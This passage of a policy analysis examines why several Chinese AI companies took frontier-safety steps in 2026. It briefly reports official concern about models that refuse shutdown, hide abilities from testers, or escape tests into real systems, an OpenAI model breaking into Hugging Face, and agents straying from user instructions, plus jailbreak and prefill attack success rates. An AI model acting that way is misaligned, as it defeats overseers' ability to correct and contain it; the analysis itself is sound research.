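| 16 October 2026 | – | – | China proposes export controls on AI hacking technology |
| 24 October 2026 | – | Moonshot announces a model trained without security material | – |
| 4 November 2026 | – | Tencent announces hacking and biology tests of Hy4 | – |
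| 16 November 2026 | – | Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with filtered data and CBRN training | – |

Five of the seven companies took their clearest step on severe risks within 94 days of one another, four of them within five weeks. Baidu doesn't seem to have taken one. If five companies had each acted on a random day between January 2025 and the end of November 2026, the chance of all five acting within 94 days of one another would be about one in 700. That figure overstates the evidence against coincidence, because whoever picks each company's clearest step already knows the dates. Still, a shared cause is much more likely than coincidence, though the companies may instead have copied one another.

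The startups' finances changed dramatically in July, but ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could have paid for the same safety work years earlier. New funding therefore can't have prompted these three to act, and whatever did may also have prompted Zhipu and Moonshot.

### Models that can carry out attacks

The models had become much better at hacking. In late 2025, researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested seven leading models on PACEbench, a set of hacking tasks that includes networks of several computers and working defences. According to AI Safety in China, the models could exploit some individual flaws, but none got past a real defence such as a web application firewall. By the summer of 2026, Kimi K3 could break into several connected computers and GLM-5.3 could sometimes complete a simulated multi-stage attack.

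Zhipu and Moonshot fit this explanation best. Each did something about a particular model after finding that it had become much better at attacking software.

The timing only partly fits the idea that companies took safety measures because their models had become good at hacking. GLM-5.2 was already unusually good at hacking when Zhipu published it in June without announcing a safety delay, and Moonshot didn't announce any filtering for Kimi K3 in July. If hacking ability did prompt the companies to act, either they waited until it passed the level that already worried outside testers, or they acted only once other people were worried too.

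ByteDance fits this explanation poorly. Seed didn't connect its new department to any dangerous result from one of its models, and the department's tasks include CBRN risks as well as agents. Tencent is a mixed case. It must have limited the training data before its testers could conclude that Hy4 did not increase the risk of hacking, so it was probably responding to what models in general could do. Baidu's inaction would fit if ERNIE 5.0 were bad at hacking, but Baidu has published no test that would show this.

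### Official signals

All seven companies answer to the same government. Official pressure can explain why several of them acted around the same time, but not why Zhipu acted two months before ByteDance or why Baidu took no visible action.

The strongest public signal of the autumn was the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. It lists risks including models that refuse orders to shut down, hide their abilities from testers, or break out of a test and into real systems. Another listed risk is that people with little skill could launch complex cyberattacks by instructing an AI system in ordinary language. TC260 also notes that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that the developer can't repair every copy.

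The framework has no legal force. But Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A company that treats safety as a matter of compliance would have good reason to prepare early.

ByteDance's department became public 29 days after the framework, and the two have much in common. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, one of the experts involved described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Seed promised its own safety evaluations and cooperation with independent testers. But designing a department, getting it approved and finding its first staff usually takes more than four weeks, so ByteDance probably began before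 the framework came out.

Zhipu acted a month before the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 was published. It may have known about the framework in advance, since companies helped to draft it, according to the official notice carried in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The notice doesn't name the companies.

Zhipu had other warnings. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that since June, officials had been holding closed-door talks about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, and that Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu were involved. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the best future models inside China. On 8 July, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought a regulatory change might be imminent, and cited GLM-5.2 as an example of how fast Chinese models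 were catching up. A company that wanted to keep publishing its weights had an obvious reason to show it could do so carefully.

However, lab leaders in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues in July that they felt no government pressure to close their models. Graylin suggests that the leaders may not have known about the plans, that officials may have disagreed among themselves, or that the restrictions under discussion were narrower than a general move to closed weights.

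Earlier signs of official interest had also produced little visible change. In October 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) described growing official concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. In February 2026, CAICT, the state research institute, added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. If official interest alone were enough to make companies act, some of them should have done so that winter.

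A defender of the government explanation could answer that the signals were still weak then. As late as November 2025, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. Xi Jinping used the phrase "loss of control" in a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, this was his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically, but the commentary expresses doubt that he meant what alignment researchers mean by it.

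### The draft export controls

On 16 October, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposal would prohibit exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. According to Reuters, the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software, but only restrict exports of tools that use AI to find flaws.

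Tencent and Alibaba drew nearly the same line between attack and defence when they chose their training data, which may have a common cause. The published draft came too late to have shaped the main training run of Qwen4-Max or Hy4, which Tencent launched 19 days after the draft. The two companies may have heard about officials' concerns earlier, or they may have drawn the line there because customers want help with defence.

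The draft is also a fairly mild threat to companies that sell AI abroad. It separates the transfer of a technology from access to a service (EconoTimes, *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reported that state media considered DeepSeek and MiniMax free to take their models abroad. An account linked to the state broadcaster added that AI companies could continue business as usual. Concordia AI likewise concluded that the controls did not mean the end of open weights.

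### Incidents with AI agents

Several AI agents misbehaved in public between July and October, which could well explain the hiring drive at ByteDance's Seed. AsiaOne linked the drive to growing scrutiny of agents in China and the United States as developers let them use the internet. One of the department's stated tasks is to keep agents within their users' instructions.

The incidents explain the other companies' steps less well. Moonshot and Zhipu worried more about people using their models to attack others than about the models acting on their own. The incidents involving Tencent's agents and a Qwen model probably came too late to have prompted the data filtering at Tencent and Alibaba.

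Incidents may also have influenced companies through the government. Two months after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, TC260 included a box in its framework about models that escaped from tests and entered real systems. If incidents prompted the official signals, the two are part of the same explanation.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that publishes a model's weights has only one chance to get the safeguards right. This could explain why Zhipu, Moonshot and Tencent all took their safety steps just before publishing the weights of a powerful model.

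Open weights make safety work more urgent, but evidently don't guarantee it. Alibaba described its data filtering and CBRN training for Qwen4-Max, whose weights it kept private, but no comparable measures for Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights it had promised to publish. ByteDance publishes the weights of only some of its models, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, yet it set up the only separate alignment department among the seven companies. Tencent published the August preview of Hy4 without a safety section in its model card.

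The decision to publish weights is often commercial. Technicians at Moonshot told a writer for The Strategist that their research team preferred open models, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed ones. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* adds that limited access to chips makes it hard for startups to serve their users while training the next model. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve some of those users.

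A shortage of chips could partly hide the effect of money on safety work. If the shortage leads startups to publish their best models, and publishing leads them to test more carefully, they may do as much safety work as the richer companies even though money helps.

### Academic ties and foreign customers

Zhipu's close links with Tsinghua University may help explain why it signed the Seoul pledge early and answered a survey that Alibaba ignored. But those links are as old as the company, so they can't explain why Zhipu first delayed a model in August 2026. University ties are also common among the richer companies. Tencent has written a safety paper with Tsinghua, and ByteDance worked with American universities on *Any-Depth Alignment*. Tencent's security specialists, rather than academics, tested Hy4.

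Foreign customers are a more plausible influence, because a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue comes from abroad. Moonshot fits this explanation. In July, after the White House accused the company of copying American models, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and export blacklisting "will be on the table", Lawfare reported. Three months later, Moonshot announced that it had made its new model worse at hacking. That could reassure a foreign bank or customer, although it doesn't address the accusation of copying.

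ByteDance doesn't fit the explanation that foreign exposure makes companies careful, because it has had a huge foreign business and hostile attention from Washington since TikTok's early years, long before it had an alignment department. Zhipu had been on the US Entity List for 19 months when it delayed GLM-5.3. MiniMax would be a good test, because if foreign sales make a company careful, its efforts to sell abroad should have produced visible work on severe risks.

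### Work that outsiders cannot see

Some of the differences may be in how much safety work companies publicize, rather than how much they do. A startup needs attention from developers and investors, so it gains more than a large company does from announcing a safety test, and it risks less by publishing a bad result. Rich companies might therefore do a good deal of testing and keep it private, which would make money look less important than it is. Companies may also show results to regulators without publishing them.

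This matters most for Baidu and ByteDance, whose model reports of early 2026 include no dangerous-capability evaluations.

However, good private safety work should make a model behave more safely in outside tests. AI Safety in China reports that in CAICT's July 2025 tests of coding models from Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of the more advanced jailbreak attempts. Prefill attacks, which write the start of a model's answer, later succeeded almost every time against ByteDance's open Seed model. A company can run private evaluations and still have weak safeguards, but these results make it unlikely that Alibaba or ByteDance was hiding a large and successful safety effort.

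### The best case for the economic explanation

The order of events at the startups still gives some support to the view that money was the obstacle. Zhipu delayed a model for safety a month after raising $4 billion. Three months after raising $3.5 billion, Moonshot published a comparison that required extra training. Neither company had announced anything similar before then.

The giants' long inaction is also weaker evidence against this view if they were short of chips rather than money. In May 2026 the US Department of Commerce approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips by about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University. All three took their main safety steps five to six months later. Expecting more chips would have made it easier for ByteDance to promise computing power to its new department.

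This is a serious argument, and it explains the timing at five companies with only two causes: new money at the startups and better access to chips at the giants. The chip explanation is weaker, because approval to buy chips doesn't mean the chips have arrived, and most of the steps needed little computing power. Tencent could have run a few hacking and biology tests on its August preview with the chips it already had.

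Moonshot also fits the argument poorly. Scientific American reported that the company was so short of chips in July that it stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3. Yet by October it had made the comparison that probably used more computing power than any other safety step on the timeline. It also had over $2 billion in new funding by May, two months before it launched Kimi K3 without announcing any filtering.

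Money may have had a less direct effect. Moonshot's extra post-training made its model much better at hacking, and this kind of training is expensive. Funding could therefore have led to a more dangerous model, and that danger could have prompted the safety work. The safety work would still have come after the funding, but this differs from the economic-constraint explanation, which holds that companies wanted to do the work and couldn't afford it.

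Zhipu and Moonshot can't show whether money leads to more safety work, because they got their money just as models, official attention and public fear were all changing. MiniMax could be a useful test, because it raised $2 billion in the same month and already had about four years of cash at the end of 2025. If it took no comparable step in 2026, money was not enough to produce one. Any serious frontier-safety work it did while it was short of cash would show that money was not necessary either.
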